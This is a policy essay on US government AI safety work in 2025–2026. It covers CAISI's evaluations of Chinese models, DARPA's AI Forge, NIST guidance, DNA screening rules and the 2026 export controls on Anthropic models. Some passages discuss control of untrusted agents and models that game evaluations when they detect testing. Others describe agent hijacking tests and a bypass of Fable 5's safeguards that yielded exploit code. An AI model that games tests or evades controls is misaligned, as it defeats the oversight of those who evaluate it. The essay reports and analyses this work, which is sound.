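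Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attributed DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag largely to three of the nine benchmarks, and CAISI's table supports them. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three, while the gap on the other six was at most 7 points. CAISI also weighted five subjects equally, though two had only one benchmark each, so the three benchmarks carried half the weight across the nine tests V4 took.

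A good reply is that several of the six benchmarks were nearly too easy to separate the best models. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95% on all three mathematics tests. CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and two of the three decisive ones used tasks that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. The third, a hacking test, is weaker evidence because CAISI ran V4 on only part of it and estimated the rest.

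Brand and Lambert pointed to a separate index from Epoch AI, a research group, which put the gap between open and closed models at roughly three to seven months. Brand believed that open models were closer to the frontier than Lambert did. All of these estimates put the Chinese models behind, and the difference between seven months and eight is a minor discrepancy.

The results on censorship have also held up fairly well. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving criticism of China, a drop of 78 points. V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 points. These refusals would look like good safeguards to a tester who counted only how often a model refused. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed from mostly Western models on Chinese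 political subjects, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. Customers of that service might not see the behaviour the center measured in the downloaded weights.

### Safety test or contest report?

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, made the harshest case against the September 2025 report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling it a "political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that the center had found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and that running them at home sends no data to China. He also objected that the center had tested models for Chinese bias but not for American bias, and that outsiders could not repeat its private tests.

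Hartford makes models that refuse almost nothing, so he has a stake in treating weak safeguards as harmless. He also wrongly claimed that the center compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when gpt-oss was one of the four models in the comparison. But his complaint about bias is hard to answer, because a test that counts only one government's propaganda can show that a model repeats it but not which model is most truthful about politics.

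His complaint about private tests is only partly right. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, so these reports are easier to check than a company's account of its own closed model. But outsiders cannot repeat the hijacking and safeguard tests used on GLM-5.2 because the center kept the questions private, which is a sensible precaution against developers training models to pass the tests.

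People with opposite views of China agree that such evaluations are useful to policy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering risks such as jailbreaks and hijacking. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) carried a Chinese translation of the proposal, with an editor's note that dismissed talk of security threats as lobbying to suppress China. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and then cost American taxpayers billions of dollars to remove. The committee recommended building an American alternative, among other measures.

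A government that wants Americans to buy American products has a motive to find faults in Chinese ones, but the faults may still be real. The same think tank cited a virology test on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%. Estimates of how far open models lag are useful even to someone who doesn't care which country wins, because they suggest how soon an ability now behind a company's filters will be available without any. The UK institute also measures this gap. In July 2026, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) relayed its finding that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk that year.

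The subjects the center chose for each report are better evidence of its purpose than Lutnick's remarks. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability scores and censorship but did not cover safeguards. The report on V4 covered only capability and cost. Both included hacking, a dangerous ability, but were otherwise much closer to market research. The center's July 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 covered safeguards again and left out prices and party narratives.

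### American models as the standard of comparison

As far as NIST's public pages show, the center has not published a report of this kind on an American model since the two joint evaluations of 2024. The closest equivalent was research on agent hijacking, for which NIST described experiments on agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Otherwise, the center has published results for American models mostly as a baseline for Chinese ones. For example, the DeepSeek V4 report shows that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges in one hacking benchmark.

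Downloadable weights justify some, but not all, of the difference in how the center treats Chinese and American models. When the center found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, it told OpenAI privately and the company fixed them. Nobody can fix every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, so the people running those copies need a public warning. But gpt-oss's weights are just as widely available, and the center has published no separate report on its safeguards. The need to warn people running downloaded copies also doesn't explain why the public should not learn about an American company's flaw after the company has fixed it.

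The imbalance grew after June 2026. Despite the reported instruction to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models, the center released the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports the following month. The GLM-5.2 report still named the American models and gave their scores, such as 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, the text of the Kimi K3 report, by the center and the UK institute, referred only to the most capable American models, without naming them. K3's score of 32% would have looked fairly close to GPT-5.5's, but it was far below the unnamed group's average. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one report and 24% in the other.

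The center's most recent published report on a Chinese model appears to be the one on Kimi K3. In late November 2026, the news section of NIST's page for the center still featured GLM-5.2.

Much of this work, especially the tests of hijacking, safeguards and hacking, would count as safety work in any country. But the center chose which models to examine by nationality, and it publicly examined weaknesses in Chinese models that it now discusses mainly in private when the developer is American. This fits the view that Washington narrowed safety to national security better than it fits either rival explanation. A government interested only in promoting American products would not have announced that DeepSeek had become cheaper. Washington would also have published a report on gpt-oss if it measured risk the same way everywhere.

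## Were the AI Action Plan's research and evaluation promises kept?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) contained the instruction for the center to examine Chinese models and the administration's main commitments on AI safety research. The plan lists these commitments as "recommended policy actions", which the administration described as near-term goals. It names agencies to carry out most of them but sets no budgets or deadlines for the research and evaluation items, so an agency could start late and spend little without clearly breaking a promise.

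### What the plan recommended

The White House asked for three measures under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, was to launch a technology programme on these subjects with the center and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. A forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan was to prioritise the same subjects. Several departments, the center, NSF and academics were to organise a hackathon where university researchers would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

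Under "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", the White House recommended five actions:

- NIST, including the center, should publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law.
- NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies should support the science of measuring and evaluating models.
- The center should bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluations.
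- The Energy Department and NSF should invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings such as farms and hospitals.
- The Commerce Department should convene NIST's AI consortium to develop new methods of measurement.

The White House added that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Dean Ball had proposed something similar that March in his example of a hospital buying software.

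The plan also asked the center to lead tests of frontier models for risks from hacking and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House argued for testing American models because they lead the world, so their dangers are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The plan called for federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. To prepare for AI incidents, it asked NIST and the center to work with industry on standards for response teams, and sought changes to the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack.

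### Why the plan tied this research to defence

The White House argued for interpretability research on the grounds that engineers know in general how language models work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, and armed forces are reluctant to rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. With research breakthroughs, the White House wrote, the country could use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

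The White House wanted to understand models so that it could use them more, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI often conclude from the same lack of understanding that developers should slow down or keep their models away from dangerous tasks. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, remarked that unpredictable models are arguably hard to trust even when the stakes are lower. The research could therefore have been justified on non-military grounds, but a military justification was more likely to win over an administration that had promised AI dominance, and it gave the work a sponsor with a large budget.

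DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, added an economic argument. Military users need systems that work with classified data, meet strict certification standards and act faster than people can supervise them. Meeting these needs brings companies no immediate profit, so DARPA expected industry to underfund the work. That argument applies at least as well to research on loss of control, which is also costly and offers no quick return.

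### What the three subjects cover

The guide defines interpretability broadly. DARPA wants methods that make a system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people, with or without access to its internals. One of its five challenges is to develop causal methods reliable enough for operators to predict how a model will behave under stress. Suppose a model identifies a vehicle in a photograph as a tank. Finding that an internal feature was active at the time shows only a correlation. If suppressing that feature changes the model's answer, that is evidence that the feature helped cause the decision. Another challenge is to trace, without looking inside the model, failures that emerge only after a long series of steps.

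DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". Its guide discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but leads to the wrong behaviour in a new situation. It also proposes research on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do. Sandbox designers should assume that the agent "may not be inherently trustworthy", because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so one option is to require approval only for high-stakes actions and monitor the rest afterwards.

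The third subject, adversarial robustness, is the ability to withstand deliberate attack. NSF described the aim as AI that keeps its integrity and performance against "a thinking adversary". Such systems would have to resist attacks like the hijacking attempts the center made on DeepSeek's models.

Much of this research agenda covers problems that loss-of-control researchers already study. DARPA warned that capable agents can game an evaluation if they detect that they are being tested, a problem Apollo Research encountered when it tested GPT-5.5. No developer has said that the center tested its models for deception or sabotage, so the known federal testing covers less of this subject than the federal research agenda does.

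But defence research serves the wider aims of AI safety only partly, for two reasons. First, DARPA repeatedly asks for controls that do not degrade "mission effectiveness" or performance. A control that makes an agent slower or less useful may still be worth having in a hospital or a power station, yet DARPA could reject it in favour of a weaker one that does not slow the agent. Second, a perfectly controllable system does whatever its operator intends. Such control would remove the danger of a model pursuing its own goals but would not protect anyone from a harmful order.

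### AI Forge so far

AI Forge is the programme that the White House asked DARPA to launch. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on the main research challenges. DARPA and NSF announced the programme on 1 June, a little over ten months after the plan, with 15 challenges divided equally among the three subjects.

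Universities will lead the projects. The agencies promise them access to the kind of computing power and models that frontier companies use, which academics rarely have. A forum of companies, universities and officials, run by a non-profit, will choose and manage the work. The agencies received nearly 130 responses to a request for information, according to *AI Forge*, DARPA's web page for the programme. Interest was wide, since each university could submit only one response, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The request was a preliminary step, which a call for abstracts and then a first "Pitch Day" would follow.

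The budget is less clear. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, put the value of each project at $750,000 to $3 million. At those rates, one project for each of the 15 challenges would cost about $11 million to $45 million. This is only an illustration, since the forum could fund several projects on one challenge and none on another. Griffin, writing on the blog of a firm that sells help with grant applications, also claimed that the programme "reshapes the AI safety funding map", which seems premature when the total budget is unknown.

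By autumn 2026 the agencies had moved on to a second set of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a web portal for applicants, lists nine of them, with assurance added as a fourth subject. Assurance means justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the new challenges is to control autonomous research and development. The House Science Committee had voted in June to extend the center's work to a similar subject, AI systems that carry out AI research.

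On the portal, applicants were promised a new schedule on 23 October, and DARPA's page mentions no awards. The programme exists, and its aims closely match the White House's recommendation, but there is no sign yet that it has paid for any research. Sixteen months is not unusually long for a new federal programme, though models change a great deal in that time. DARPA seems to recognise this, since it plans to revise the list of challenges every six months.

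### Guidelines and test methods from NIST

NIST made more visible progress on evaluations. Its first relevant draft, NIST AI 800-2, covered benchmarks that software runs and scores automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and observed that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary guidance for anyone who tests language models or agents. The White House had asked for more specific guidelines to help each federal agency test systems for its own mission and legal duties. General guidance helps with that but does not tell a benefits office, for instance, how to check whether a chatbot complies with disability law.

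NIST also published advice on the statistics of testing. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST highlighted generalised linear mixed models, a family of methods related to the one the center used to estimate DeepSeek V4's lag. These methods can treat the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of questions of varying difficulty. An evaluator can then estimate how well an AI model would do on similar questions outside the test, with a margin of error that accounts for which questions happened to be sampled. According to NIST, the methods measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler ones if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly. A wrong assumption about how difficulty varies can produce a precise but misleading answer.

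In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will provide "exclusive data" to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Like the center's own private tests, these data make it harder for developers to train models to pass the evaluation, so the platform contributes to the science of measurement that the White House wanted to support. Whether it contributes to safety depends on the areas NIST selects, because a performance test may measure ordinary usefulness rather than danger.

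On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against AI systems, with a focus on agents. It classifies attacks by when they occur in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes possible defences. The draft offers a shared vocabulary, which is a modest contribution to robustness, but security teams need one before they can compare attacks or write standards for defending against them.

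### DualChem

The most concrete new test is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the center developed with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and other infrastructure for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of an agreement that the two announced in February 2025, when the center was still called AISI. The project therefore began before the AI Action Plan and continued after the center was renamed. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry as the first subject.

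Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, measuring how accurate their answers were and how closely their assessments of each question's risk matched the experts'.

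The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about four percentage points, so the best models were clearly better than the typical one. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to help more when the reverse was true, but they found no such pattern.

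This result suggests a weakness in safeguards that testing with openly malicious requests would miss. A model can learn to refuse a question that mentions poison gas and still fail to weigh the risks of an innocent-looking question about the same chemistry. Most people who ask such questions have legitimate reasons, so a high rate of answering is not in itself a failure. The more serious finding is that the models' willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit.

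Scale has a commercial interest in the project. Fenkell hoped it would be a "blueprint" for future work and said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in other subjects. The questions are also private, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. Both are reasons to treat the exact scores with caution, but the partnership is still good evidence that the center was building new tests for dangerous capabilities late in 2026.

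### Measuring what a model adds

Sehwag also wanted to know how much extra ability a novice could gain by using a model, which is called uplift. A benchmark cannot measure uplift directly. If a model answers 67% of chemistry questions correctly, a novice might still be unable to use the answers, or might have found the same information in a textbook.

Researchers usually measure uplift by randomly dividing volunteers into two groups and giving both the same harmless task, chosen because it requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates.

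If six of 20 people succeed with the model and four of 20 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points. The model could have helped people a lot, made no difference or even hindered them. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about six points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the model had helped. Few laboratories can recruit that many volunteers for days of difficult work. The result also depends on the comparison. The biology tests of GPT-5.5 used an older model as the baseline, not a person working without one.

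The center took up this subject on 24 November 2026 with draft SP 2400-801, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It asked for comments by 22 February 2027, so the guidance is not yet final. The subject matters to the debate over "demonstrable risks" because a good uplift study is one of the strongest ways to show that a model increases the danger of misuse. Such a study measures what people can do with the model, not just what information the model contains. Common standards would also make it harder for a company to present an inconclusive result from a small, weak experiment as evidence of safety.

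### Rules for synthetic DNA

Within the plan, the administration went furthest beyond Biden on biosecurity. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to attest that they were following the rules.

Scientists who receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA will have to block any job that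 a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. NIST will write the standards and test the screening systems by attacking them, while the health department will maintain the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

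The policy is almost exactly what the White House recommended in 2025, when it asked for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". But NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that the policy came 15 months after the deadline Trump had set in an earlier executive order, and it will not take full effect until October 2027.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which is based on an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that someone could order short fragments from several suppliers and join them, and noted that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or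 buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

The largest gap in the rules is that they don't cover private laboratories. Suppliers with both public and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. But a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a person planning an attack would presumably look for such a supplier. NTI therefore wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market through two bills that already have bipartisan support.

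### Cuts at the National Science Foundation

Critics at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that cuts to NSF undercut the AI Action Plan. The plan's text supports their argument, since it names NSF as a partner in the DARPA programme, the hackathon, the science of evaluation and the testbeds. A university can't easily take on a $2 million interpretability project if it has lost the grants that trained the students who would work on it. DARPA says it wants to build a durable research community, but short projects alone are unlikely to do that.

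The administration could reply that NSF was spending new money on AI. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was the only witness at a House hearing on the plan. His office had led the writing of the plan and was overseeing its execution. The background paper for that hearing, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists several NSF initiatives that followed the plan's recommendations:

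- up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with the help of AI;
- $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chip company Nvidia, for open AI models for science;
- an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data.

These programmes support the use of AI in science more than they support AI safety. They may still help safety researchers indirectly, because studying a model's internal workings requires its weights and a good deal of computing power. The critics could still be right, since an agency can fund large AI projects while cutting the ordinary grants that other research depends on.

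The committee's Republican majority published the paper and had good reason to list the administration's successes. Yet for interpretability, control and robustness, the paper only repeated the AI Action Plan's recommendation, which suggests that it had not been carried out. The paper did much the same for the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, adding only that NSF had asked the public for ideas in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan appeared.

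### Delivery by December 2026

| Promise | Responsible agencies | Evidence to date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with the center and NSF | AI Forge announced in June 2026; projects worth $750,000 to $3 million each; total budget unclear | Started; no known awards |
| Priority for these subjects in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan | White House science office | Request for public input in April 2025 | Unclear |
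| Hackathon for university researchers | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the center, NSF | No confirmed event | Unclear |
| Evaluation guidelines for federal agencies | NIST and the center | General drafts on benchmarks and uplift | Partly kept |
| Science of measurement | NIST, Energy Department, NSF | Statistical advice; AI Technology Evaluation | Under way |
| Meetings on evaluation twice a year | The center | No confirmed meetings | Unclear |
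| Testbeds for AI in real-world settings | Energy Department, NSF | NSF's remote laboratories answer a different recommendation | Unclear |
| Tests of frontier models for security risks | The center, with other agencies | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Kept |
| Tests of adversaries' models | The center, with security agencies | At least five reports on Chinese models | Kept |
| New evaluations relevant to national security | The center, security agencies, research institutions | DualChem, made with a private company | Under way |
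| Screening of synthetic DNA for funded researchers | Not specified in the plan | Policy of November 2026 | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
| AI in plans for incident response | NIST, the center, Homeland Security and others | No confirmed changes | Unclear |

An agency may have acted on a promise whose status is unclear. Officials can hold a meeting or amend a response manual without attracting much attention, whereas agencies announce new benchmarks in press releases.

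The promises with the best evidence of delivery concern hacking, weapons and Chinese models, as we would expect if Washington had narrowed safety to national security. That narrowing would also explain why DARPA leads the interpretability programme and why the White House justified it by military need. But AI Forge also includes the question of how to contain an agent whose goals differ from its operator's, a danger that Lutnick left out of the center's tasks. If the agencies fund that work and let universities publish it, a programme designed for defence could contribute more to research on loss of control than anything AISI had published by January 2025.

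## Does the 2026 review of new models amount to a safety regime?

AI Forge may take years to change how companies build models, but the review that Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026 covers models that are almost ready for release. Within four weeks of the order, his administration had restricted the most advanced models of two American companies, a step with no equivalent under Biden.

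Still, the 2026 review of new models may not amount to a safety regime. Under a settled system of review, developers would know which models need checking, what the testers look for, what result would delay a release and where to appeal. The order specifies little of this, and in June the government acted before the order's process existed.

### Executive Order 14409

Concern about hacking prompted the order. In April, Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos with selected partners instead of releasing it publicly, according to The Information. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the hacking abilities of Mythos and an OpenAI model had worried Washington. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, mentions ten weeks of work with officials as they developed their approach, which puts the start in late April.

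Axios reported that the order stalled for weeks amid infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the review should be. A May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the version Trump signed gives it 30. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 in April and previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so a 90-day review would have lasted longer than the gap between the two models.

Much of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the defence of computer networks. The part on new models begins with a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop it and decide how high a model must score to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA and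 White House officials. NIST's director is only consulted, and the order does not mention the center.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it significant that an intelligence agency would take the lead in judging commercial products. It also pointed out that the public can usually comment when federal agencies set standards, but can't comment on classified criteria.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date when the developer plans to give it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. Some news reports described this as access before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else gets it.

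The partners are meant to get a head start on attackers. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Without coordination, dozens of organisations might run the same model on the same software and report the same flaws. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and get patches for the worst out first.

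Giving defenders early access to new models is a sensible plan against hacking, because defenders can use the same ability as attackers and can repair software in weeks. It would work much less well against other dangers. A hospital with early access to a model that can help design a virus has no equivalent of a software patch to install, and early access for banks doesn't stop a model from deceiving its developer.

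The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House repeated the point in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", although Biden's order had no licensing requirement either.

### Where a developer may refuse

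Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and plans to give it to a group of banks on 1 October. If the company takes part fully, officials can have the model from 1 September. The table shows the model's path through the process.

| Stage | What the order provides | May the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the model is covered | The NSA's director decides, using the classified test | Yes; it need not ask |
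| Government access from 1 September | Up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets | Yes; it can also offer less time |
| Testers find a dangerous ability | No pass mark, and no power to delay the release | Yes; it can ignore the finding |
| Choosing partners | The company and the government select them together | Yes; it can give the model to the banks anyway |
| Sharing software flaws | Voluntary work with the clearinghouse | Yes |
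| Public release | No approval needed | Nothing to refuse |

The order does not specify whether the NSA can designate a model without a request from its developer. Even if the agency did, the designation alone would impose no duty on the developer.

On paper, the company can decline at every stage. But the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on new models, and another clause preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If the Commerce Department uses export law to stop the company from serving foreign customers, the order does not protect the company.

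### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department did this ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

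Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

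Anthropic later traced the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

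If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have made possible. Because the government published no evidence, outsiders could not compare the two cases.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.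 Lutnick's restriction applied to every foreign national, including those from allied countries.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only answers to their questions, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

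Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the directive based on distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. If foreign users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because people can also reverse engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export. It concludes that the directive's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain".

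Anthropic complied, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion had employees in Canada who could no longer use Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate dispute, so the courts may never decide whether the directive was lawful.

Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House, including Jay Obernolte, had already asked Lutnick to explain the directive. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked about the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler,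 who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

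By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it reported blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also said that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and people who used Fable 5 to defend their own systems had lost access to it for more than two weeks.

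The terms of the settlement may outlast the dispute. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power to help with testing.

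Much of this resembles the order's voluntary framework, but with a threat against companies that refuse. After June, Anthropic could in theory still have refused to show the government its next model, but it would have had good reason to expect another letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

As far as is publicly known, the government never sent OpenAI such a letter. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was suddenly becoming stricter.

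OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a staff memo quoted by The Decoder that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". In public, OpenAI used softer language, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. If OpenAI would have dropped any name that officials objected to, their feedback was in practice the same as approval.

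After more tests by the center and meetings with officials, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public two days later, Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. The restriction had lasted 13 days.

The government had better grounds for caution here than it had shown in Anthropic's case. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws. In British tests, Sol completed the simulated attack on a corporate network far more often than GPT-5.5. But OpenAI argued that the model was better at helping people fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In its tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The company planned two more weeks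 of attacks by human testers during the limited release, so the delay at least gave it time to look for weaknesses before millions of people had access.

The role of fear in OpenAI's decision is harder to judge. OpenAI was already discussing the launch with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models. It had thought a staggered release possible, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Fable 5 was still offline on the day OpenAI agreed to these terms, which the company said should not become the "long-term default".

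Neither of these June interventions followed the process in the order. The NSA's benchmark was not due until August, so neither company's models could yet have been designated as covered. The testers publicly linked to both cases worked for the center, which the order does not mention.

### The framework finished in August

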